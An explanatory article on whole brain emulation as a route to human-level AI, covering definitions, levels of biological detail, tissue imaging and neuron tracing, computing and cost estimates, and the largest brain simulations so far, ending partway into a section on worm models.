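# Whole brain emulation as a route to AI, and its effects on neuroscience and neurotechnology

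## What is whole brain emulation, and how could it lead to other technologies?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed method of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, convert the scan into a software model and run it on suitable hardware. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave much as the original brain would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The neuroscientist Randal Koene recalls in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) that he coined the term in early 2000. He found the older phrase "mind uploading" confusing because he took it to mean moving a mind out of its brain, and he wanted a name for the working copy.

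Most technical discussion of whole brain emulation still starts from a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The subject attracts attention partly because an emulated person would be a human-level AI that its makers had copied instead of designed. It also attracts attention because the work relies on the same microscopes, brain maps and neuron models as the rest of neuroscience, so even a failed attempt could advance other technologies, including some that nobody set out to build.

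### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along a longer fibre, the axon, as spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. A tiny gap, the synapse, usually separates the axon from the next neuron. A spike arriving there releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the next neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. Calum Chace writes in *Surviving AI* (2015) that the human brain has about 85 billion neurons, each with perhaps a thousand connections.

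Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Some of these changes fade quickly, but learning and memory depend on lasting ones, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A brain also contains chemicals that act more diffusely. Sandberg and Bostrom count about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which alter how neurons respond and so affect mood, learning and perception. A description of a brain's state at one moment would therefore need more than a list of which neurons are firing. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, include ion concentrations and the density of receptors in that state.

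A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. The map is static and doesn't show neural activity. The standard example is *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons, whose wiring biologists published in 1986. A researcher whose work MIT's McGovern Institute describes points out that scientists have still failed to emulate the worm's brain activity, and he concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. He would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. An emulation therefore needs both a connectome and a functional model, which is a set of rules for how each neuron responds to input and how it changes.

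### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. A simulation, in their usage, need only reproduce outward results. They give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state x(t) at time t, an input I and an output O(t). The state changes by a rule f and produces output by a rule g:

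x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has a state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's when both start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This extra condition excludes a model whose internal workings differ from the brain's but whose G still produces matching outputs.

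Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge a flaw in the strict version, which is that no copy would track its original for long. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy does something the original could equally well have done.

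*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it copies.

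Ordinary brain simulation, as practiced in computational neuroscience, falls between the diary model and an emulation. A neuroscientist might simulate a patch of cortex with simplified neurons and typical wiring to test a hypothesis about vision. The simulation includes only some of the real mechanisms and doesn't copy any individual animal. A partial brain emulation is a model or method that captures some of the brain's working mechanisms without reproducing a whole brain. A data-driven copy of one retina would be an example.

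Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's algorithms or architecture without copying any particular brain. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes it as AI that mimics some aspects of how the cortex is organised, without the fidelity an emulation needs. Its builders would copy only the biological features they find useful.

Neuromorphic hardware is distinct from neuromorphic AI, despite the similar name. It consists of chips that run networks of spiking artificial neurons efficiently. A conventional computer moves data back and forth between memory and processor, whereas the brain interweaves the two, and the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Tech 2015* (2015) describes neuromorphic chips as an attempt to mimic the brain's arrangement. The motive is largely to save electricity. Chirimuuta notes in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that the energy use of large neural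 networks has revived interest in such chips, though how brain-like they must become to match the brain's efficiency is an open question. Neuromorphic AI could run on ordinary processors, and a neuromorphic chip could run a network that isn't based on a brain scan.

The remaining category is AI not modelled on the brain. Engineers build it without copying brain mechanisms in detail, and older texts call it "de novo" AI. Today's large language models belong to this category, although their artificial neural networks took their name and some early inspiration from biology.

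### Copying without understanding

The roadmap's central hypothesis is that people can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A computer would repeatedly apply those rules to every part, and thought and behaviour should emerge as they do in the original. Suppose that rhythmic firing across many neurons helps a person perceive colour and shape as belonging to one object. If the rhythm arises from the properties of individual neurons and their connections, then a correct model of those neurons and connections will produce it, even if the programmers don't know about it.

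In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson compares whole brain emulation to moving software between computers. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can write an emulator for the old machine's language without looking at how the program works. The analogy is helpful but understates the difficulty, because the programmer usually has a manual for the old machine and no such manual exists for neurons.

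Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers would still need theories to work out which data matter, and some understanding of higher-level brain function to check whether a model is working. Their roadmap predicts that researchers will have broad knowledge of cells and synapses but a limited understanding of intelligence or consciousness.

The hypothesis also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine detail underneath. For example, one can predict what a computer program will do from its bits, without following the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies feed into large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones makes wrong predictions. If the brain has a level below which detail stops mattering, an emulation can leave out everything below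 it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They propose to test this by modelling small pieces of nervous system at several resolutions and seeing which models behave like the tissue.

Their candidates for the right level come from a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

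| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, with the wiring typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
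| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The ways proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

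A level 1 model needs little computing power but requires a deep theory of what each brain area computes. Further down the table, a level 10 model requires little theory beyond well-understood physics, but needs an enormous amount of computing power and data. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two thought that a more abstract model might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were the opinions of a small group of interested people in 2007. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary as unresolved.

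Sandberg and Bostrom use a second scale to rank models by how well they work, separately from how much detail they contain. It begins with a parts list and a complete scan, which combine into a brain database. Running the database might produce recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. The levels above that concern consciousness and personal identity, which the roadmap mostly leaves to philosophers.

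### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Programmers can engineer it from the ground up, study the brain and use some key features of its architecture, or copy a particular person's brain, which is emulation. Eth notes that the boundaries are blurry, since a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between the second and third routes.

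All the routes need computing hardware. Engineered AGI otherwise needs only AI research. Brain-inspired AGI needs an understanding from neuroscience of the principles by which brains process information, though its builders can fill any gaps with their own algorithms. Emulation also needs neuroscience, but it relies more on knowledge of the brain's details than on principles, and it needs more hardware to simulate those details.

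Eth thinks emulation also needs nanoscale probes to observe synapses at work in a living brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect that automated microscopes scanning dead tissue, plus laboratory experiments on living cells, could supply enough information. Eth points to the amount of computation that goes on inside cells and how often it has surprised biologists. This shows that the detail inside cells exists, but not how much of it an emulation must include, which is the scale-separation question again.

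Emulation and brain-inspired AI both draw on neuroscience and hardware, and Eth observes that technology that brings emulation closer will often bring brain-inspired AI closer too.

### How the research spreads

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology makes another likely to follow or to arrive sooner. He suggests that a push towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, and that a successful emulation might lead to a more powerful AI of some other design. Progress in AI can also speed up work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI software with much of the recent progress in tracing neurons through microscope images.

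A spillover is any effect of research on a technology or field other than the one it aimed at. It may be slight, as when a laboratory in another field adopts a better staining method. A coupling is a spillover strong enough that anyone who funds or restrains one technology is also, knowingly or not, making a decision about the other.

Emulation is unusually prone to both because it needs so many things at once. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2013) describes it as depending on a complex network of prerequisite technologies. Sandberg and Bostrom note, however, that mass markets drive progress in computing, and that general research drives progress in microscopy and computational neuroscience. Only a few areas depend mainly on the goal of emulation, including handling very large numbers of tissue blocks and automatically identifying cell types and synapses in images. An account of spillover should credit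 emulation research only with what it adds or speeds up, not with faster computers that would have come anyway.

The effects can travel through instruments, data, models and people.

One example of an instrument is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. It also preserves labels that identify particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a promising way to map mammalian brains. A laboratory that studies a brain disease can use the same method even if it has no interest in emulation.

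Brain data can be useful long before anyone uses them to run a model. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a database of the brain's parts, with the shapes of its neurons and the location, size and type of its synapses, would do for brain research what genomics did for cell biology. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* points out that insight from such data might also help AI developers build neuromorphic AI.

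The roadmap's example of a useful model is the virtual test animal. Biomedical researchers could test a hypothesis faster and more cheaply on an emulated animal than on a live one, provided the two had been shown to respond alike. The demand for that proof would encourage better validation methods, which emulation needs anyway.

People who work on brain emulation can take their skills into other fields, but there are few of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if one counts neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software. The two groups can be hard to separate. The MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden, for example, told Mark O'Connell for *To Be a Machine* (2017) that his goal was to "solve the brain" and that he expected neuroprosthetic replacements for parts of it. O'Connell concluded that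 Boyden's research was exactly the kind that emulation requires, whether or not emulation was its purpose. An engineer trained in such a laboratory could take its methods to a maker of brain implants or to an AI company.

Emulation research raises two questions. One is whether a human emulation, neuromorphic AI or AI not modelled on the brain will arrive first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom guesses that emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude copy of a mind. The other question is what else the research would produce, from medical tools to devices that read or alter mental states, even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

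## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

To emulate a human brain, a laboratory would have to preserve it, slice or swell it, image it finely enough to show synapses, and trace every neuron through the images. Researchers would then have to work out how each neuron behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, give it a body or at least some inputs, and test whether it acts like a brain. Scanning destroys the tissue, so they couldn't go back for a measurement they had missed.

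### Preserving and cutting the tissue

In animal work, technicians preserve the brain's structure by filling it with a chemical fixative as the animal dies, and then remove the brain. The images must be detailed enough to show synapses, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 200 to 800 nanometres across, and the thinnest axons, which they put at about 50. They report that specialists want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres.

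For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal and typically cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. They can lose very few sections, because a single torn one can interrupt the tracing of every neuron that crosses it. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images. Before sectioning a large brain, technicians must divide it into slabs about a millimetre thick, and smooth cuts get harder to make as the brain gets bigger.

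Expansion microscopy starts with thicker slices, typically 50 to 70 micrometres. Technicians soften each slice in its gel so that the tissue swells evenly when they add water. To expand it further, they repeat the process with more gels. Routine protocols enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times, and recent ones reach 40 times. Nobody has tried this on anything close to a whole human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list distortion and differences between batches as unsolved problems at that scale.

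### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the synapse-level brain maps so far. The fastest scan with 91 beams at once. Electron microscope images show the shape of a neuron in great detail but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line a membrane. Modellers need that chemistry to estimate how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires.

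LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, expands tissue about 16-fold and images it with a standard light microscope. Staining all the protein reveals the cells' shapes, and labeling particular proteins distinguishes excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in the same images. The method can also reveal gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which electron microscopes usually miss. Tavakoli and colleagues traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects.

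ExA-SPIM is a much faster light microscope for expanded tissue. It has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but at a resolution too low to follow every neuron.

| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN | ExA-SPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Below 10 nm sideways; section thickness limits depth | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | 250 nm sideways, 750 nm in depth |
| Voxels per second | 100 to 200 million, allowing for downtime | About 17 million | 946 million |
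| Molecular information | Very little | Labels for chosen proteins, including synapse types and gap junctions | Coloured labels on a sparse set of neurons |
| Can it trace every neuron? | Yes | Yes, in small volumes so far | No |

Comparing voxel rates understates LICONN's speed, because its voxels have about 2.4 times the volume of the 10-nanometre cubes that electron microscopists assume in their plans. One electron microscope running at 200 million voxels a second would image about 6 cubic millimetres a year, and one LICONN microscope about 1.3. The electron microscope can also cost millions of dollars, whereas LICONN ran on ordinary laboratory equipment.

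Zanichelli and colleagues argue that LICONN is slow because of its microscope, not its tissue preparation, so faster optics could close the gap. That is plausible, but nobody has combined ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. ExA-SPIM's developers plan a new lens with a lateral resolution of 50 to 150 nanometres, which would still be coarser than LICONN's 20. Capturing molecular detail also takes time. Kang and colleagues (2024) had to stain and image one mouse specimen repeatedly to map more than 20 proteins.

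### How long a scan would take

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. Their arithmetic is correct. A volume of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres, so a single microscope recording 2 × 10⁸ voxels a second would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years. That speed is at the top of the realistic range. At the bottom, imaging would take twice as long.

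A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The online *Research Report* (2025) from the same project puts the mouse brain at 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, which would raise the ratio to between 2,600 and 2,900 but leave the human total unchanged, since that depends only on the size of the human brain. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes running day and night. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate of 30,000, which roughly agrees.

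At the speed Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated, LICONN would need about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. If someone managed to run it at ExA-SPIM's voxel rate, it would need about 16,000. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so buying enough of them to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting staff, chemicals or repeat rounds of staining. That would be a large but not absurd industrial project.

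Storage is less of an obstacle. A human brain imaged at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. But software can already compress electron microscope images 128-fold without harming later tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes. The largest data centres hold several exabytes each.

### Tracing the neurons

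Software aligns the images and groups the voxels into neurons. It can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge pieces of different neurons. Human proofreaders correct these errors, and their labour has been the main cost of mapping mammalian brains.

The best human evidence comes from Shapson-Coe and colleagues, who in 2024 mapped about one cubic millimetre of cortex removed from an epilepsy patient. Their software found about 16,000 cells. Experts then spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release contained only 104 finished cells. At 3.5 hours each, correcting a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year.

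This extrapolation is crude and could be too low or too high, but either way nobody could proofread a human brain by hand. It may be too low because the tissue was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so the experts were correcting fragments of neurons whose branches ran out of the sample. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local axon of a single pyramidal neuron, a large and heavily branched cell, took about 40 hours in mouse cortex. The estimate may be too high because 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and cells that small should be quicker to check.

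The standard cost estimate for the mouse comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the Wellcome report estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. But the 2025 brain emulation report, which Schons led, cites the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". The higher range fits the other evidence better. It works out to $100 to $300 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, while proofreading a difficult neuron costs about $400 at current wages. It is also consistent with proofreading making up more than 95 percent of a project's cost, a figure Zanichelli and colleagues take from the Wellcome study. At $1 billion, proofreading would make up only about 80 percent.

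Automated tracing has since lowered these estimates substantially. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining neuron fragments, then uses a separate model to judge which results are shaped like real neurons. Its developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 84 gives between $83 million and $250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Schons now thinks a full mouse brain map is possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

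The 84-fold figure comes from a preprint that used high-quality images from one type of microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it still needs validating on other data. Even an 84-fold reduction would only cut the 300 billion hours for a human brain to about 3.6 billion, so a human map would require software that hardly ever needs a person to check it.

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins. These act as a barcode, so software can match two pieces of one neuron even where the tissue between them is damaged. In mouse hippocampus this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Using 25 markers would give about 33 million possible codes for a human brain's 80-odd billion neurons, so many neurons would share a code. Zanichelli and colleagues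 calculate that only about 10 million neurons would be confused with a connected cell. Delivery is a bigger problem, because the viruses they describe reach just 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins while they're alive, so the method couldn't help with a brain preserved without them.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

A finished map would show where a brain's neurons connect. Researchers would still need the functional model's rules for each neuron.

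In principle, the builders of an emulation could learn what neurons do by recording every neuron in a living brain and adjusting the model until it matched. This isn't possible in mammals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes that can see single cells reach only the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that the builders of a human emulation would have to infer most of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

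There is some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. But strength is only one property of a synapse, and the others are easier or harder to infer depending largely on how slowly they change.

**Milliseconds.** This is the timescale of spikes, and neuroscientists have modelled it for more than a century. In the simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage u follows

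τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

where u₀ is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed and represents the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the membrane. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, to capture computation within its branches. They still don't know how much of this detail an emulation needs, but they can test any of these models against recordings of real cells.

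For hundreds of milliseconds to seconds after it has been active, a synapse may respond more weakly or more strongly. The Tsodyks-Markram model treats the synapse as having a limited supply of transmitter. Each spike uses some of it, and the supply then recovers. This simple model fits laboratory data well.

**Minutes to days.** This is where lasting plasticity begins. The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, adjusts a synapse's strength w according to the interval Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

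Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first, and Δw = −A₋e^(−|Δt|/τ₋) if the receiver does

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be. The rule matches some experiments but doesn't capture how the change depends on bursts and firing frequency. More elaborate versions include the effects of several spikes at a time or of calcium entering the cell.

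Over days to weeks, neurons grow new connections and prune old ones, so the wiring diagram itself changes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely can't track these changes reliably.

The slower processes are the least certain part of the project, mainly because they're hard to observe. The microscopes that can map every synapse in a piece of tissue work on dead tissue, so they can't show how those synapses changed over time. Experimenters can follow a few living synapses with electrodes, but lasting changes involve long chains of chemical reactions that are hard to monitor as they happen. Hundreds of neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act over long periods, may also influence how circuits behave, but researchers have validated sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides combined.

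A small mistake in a plasticity rule may also do more damage than a small mistake in a firing rule. The model would keep applying the wrong rule to its synapses, so its wiring could drift further from anything the real brain would have developed. Leaving out lasting plasticity could avoid this problem, and the hardware estimates in the 2025 report do leave it out. But Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that such an emulation couldn't form new memories.

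### Could machine learning fill the gaps?

Researchers may not need to measure everything, because a machine learning system could infer the rest. This already works for some steps. AI models trained on LICONN images can trace neurons, and they can also predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the tissue's shape alone, which could save rounds of staining. New simulators also let researchers tune models of biological neurons with gradient descent, the method AI developers use to train neural networks.

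Machine learning can predict brain activity without a wiring diagram. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network predicted how neurons would respond to films they hadn't seen, and its central part could be reused for new mice. But it learned what visual neurons do without copying how they are connected, so under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions it's a simulation rather than an emulation. It also depended on a kind of recording that nobody could make across a whole human brain.

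The more promising plan, which Zanichelli and colleagues favour, is to map the brains and record the neural activity of the same small animals, train a model to predict function from structure, and apply it to the structure of larger brains. The plan could fail for two reasons. First, very different settings of a neuron model can produce the same activity, so a system trained only on passive recordings may learn the wrong mechanism. Experimenters can reduce that risk by switching chosen neurons on and off with light and observing the effects. Second, the rules governing fish or fly neurons may not apply to human ones, and researchers can find out only by testing them on mammalian tissue. Schons describes the whole approach as speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

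Data are scarce even for the simplest animals. One analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found that highly predictive models of the worm *C. elegans* would need almost ten times more recordings than exist. The short summary of their project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

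Machine learning has the least data to work with on plasticity. To learn a rule for lasting change, a system would need many examples of synapses measured before and after they change, with a record of the activity in between. Researchers can't yet collect these across an intact circuit. Better AI could help them choose experiments and interpret the results, but they would still have to run the experiments and wait days for living tissue to change.

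### How much computing it needs

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), needed to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail. Their estimates span many orders of magnitude.

| Level of detail | Processing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
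| Ion channels and voltages | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the one for spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ operations a second, looks too low. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10¹⁵ connections, with 10 operations for each connection at each time step and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹.

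El Capitan, a US supercomputer that cost around $600 million, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. That is roughly the capacity needed to emulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons, but El Capitan is thousands of times too slow for the next, more detailed level.

Zanichelli and colleagues considered a simple case with integrate-and-fire neurons, and a detailed one with Tsodyks-Markram synapses and five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels in every neuron. They conclude that emulating a human brain in the detailed case would take a very large computer cluster, but that the biggest AI systems could be large enough. One of these, xAI's Colossus, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. They stress that the detailed case is not an upper limit. Some biologists would want hundreds of compartments per neuron, and both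 cases leave out neuromodulators, long-term plasticity and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells.

Most brain simulations are limited by how fast computers can move data, rather than by raw arithmetic. To simulate time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a computer has to update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Schons estimates that a human brain made of very simple neurons would take up one to three petabytes of memory. Reading one petabyte 10,000 times a second means moving 10¹⁹ bytes a second, and the processors sit idle until the data arrives. Memory capacity is also a problem. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of today's top AI chips, holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model alone would take between 3,500 and 10,500 of them.

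Once the model is spread over thousands of chips, the chips have to exchange data on which neurons have fired. A neuron may connect to thousands of others, many of them on different machines, and the cables between machines carry far less data than the chips could process. This gap has been widening. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

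Programmers can avoid much of the computation with event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Human cortical neurons often fire just 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, so most updates in an ordinary simulation change very little. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven simulation would cut the processing requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. It wouldn't reduce the memory requirement, because the computer still has to store the idle synapses. The savings are also smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, and few simulators for ordinary AI chips support the method yet.

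### The largest simulations so far

In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and connected them at random, following statistical patterns based on anatomical studies. The model reproduced the neural firing behind a reflex eye movement, with realistic firing rates, but ran 578 times slower than real time.

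Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China went further in work published in 2024, simulating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, communication between the processors caused most of the delay, and the run covered about five minutes of brain activity.

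The simulation by Lu and colleagues had as many neurons as a human brain, but it wasn't a copy of one. They estimated the wiring from brain scans of a member of their team, using voxels three millimetres wide, each covering about two million neurons on average. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. After tuning, the simulated activity correlated at 0.75 with the person's real scans across the cortex. But those scans measure blood flow averaged over huge numbers of cells, so many different wirings could have produced the same match. The run is good evidence that computers can handle a network of this size, but very little evidence about whether anyone could give such a network the right wiring.

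The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland chose detail over size. Its 2024 model of part of a rat's cortex has 4.2 million neurons, each with many compartments and ion channels, and 14.2 billion synapses. That is about 3,400 synapses per neuron, which is much closer to biology, but the model has 20,000 times fewer neurons than a human brain. The wiring was again inferred. The software placed neurons of realistic shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, then pruned the connections to match measured densities.

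### A body and a test

A brain with no input soon stops working normally, so an emulation would need a body to control and an environment to sense. Simulating these would be comparatively easy. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed body would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and a convincing environment several times that, a tiny fraction of what the brain would need. A crude body and a video-game world might be enough for early tests.

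It's less clear how closely the body must resemble the original. People tune their movements to the length of their own limbs, and hormones from the body affect mood and motivation, so an emulation in a standard body might move clumsily or feel unlike itself. But people who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants adapt and remain the same person. An emulation with working plasticity could presumably do the same.

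Researchers would then have to check that the emulation works. They can compare a model with recordings it wasn't trained on, or silence some neurons in both the model and the animal and see whether the effects match. They can also test behaviour. Zador and colleagues (2023) propose an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like a real one in new situations. But behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy, since a model could behave correctly while working differently from the brain.

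A human emulation would be much harder to check than an animal one. Hardly any recordings of single human neurons would exist for comparison, and researchers can't switch individual neurons on and off in a living person's brain as they can in a mouse's. Most current tests are also short. In a leading benchmark, zebrafish models have to predict 30 seconds of activity, and a model with a bad plasticity rule could pass easily and still go wrong after a week. To catch such errors, researchers would have to run an emulation for days or weeks and compare how it learns with how real animals learn. Today's speeds make this impractical for large brains. For example, a simulation running 100 times slower than real time takes almost two years to simulate one week.

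### What it might cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* roughly estimates that it would cost low hundreds of millions of dollars to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, more than $1 billion for a mouse, and more than $10 billion for a human. Schons and his colleagues want small animals to be emulated first, partly because this would show which biological details matter before anyone pays to measure them in a large brain.

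Schons expects the first complete human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but this assumes that prices will fall. At today's equipment costs, he calculates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion. He says that even his estimates for the mouse could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic to the species, because they would combine data from many individuals. He considers copying a particular person a further and more speculative step.

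## How well do today's brain models reproduce real animals?

Nobody has emulated any animal's whole brain, not even the worm's, but the best models reproduce particular reflexes and circuits, sometimes from little more than a wiring diagram. How much such a success proves depends on how much of the behaviour came from the wiring and how much came from parameters the modellers trained or set by hand.

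### The worm

Biologists have mapped about ten complete connectomes of *C. elegans* since the original in 1986, covering both sexes and several stages of development. But a map of synapses leaves out signals that bypass them, such as neuropeptides that diffuse through the tissue and affect cells not connected to the ones that released them. As Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, the worm's wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through its nervous system. Researchers can't yet fill the gaps by recording the whole system, because the most complete recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

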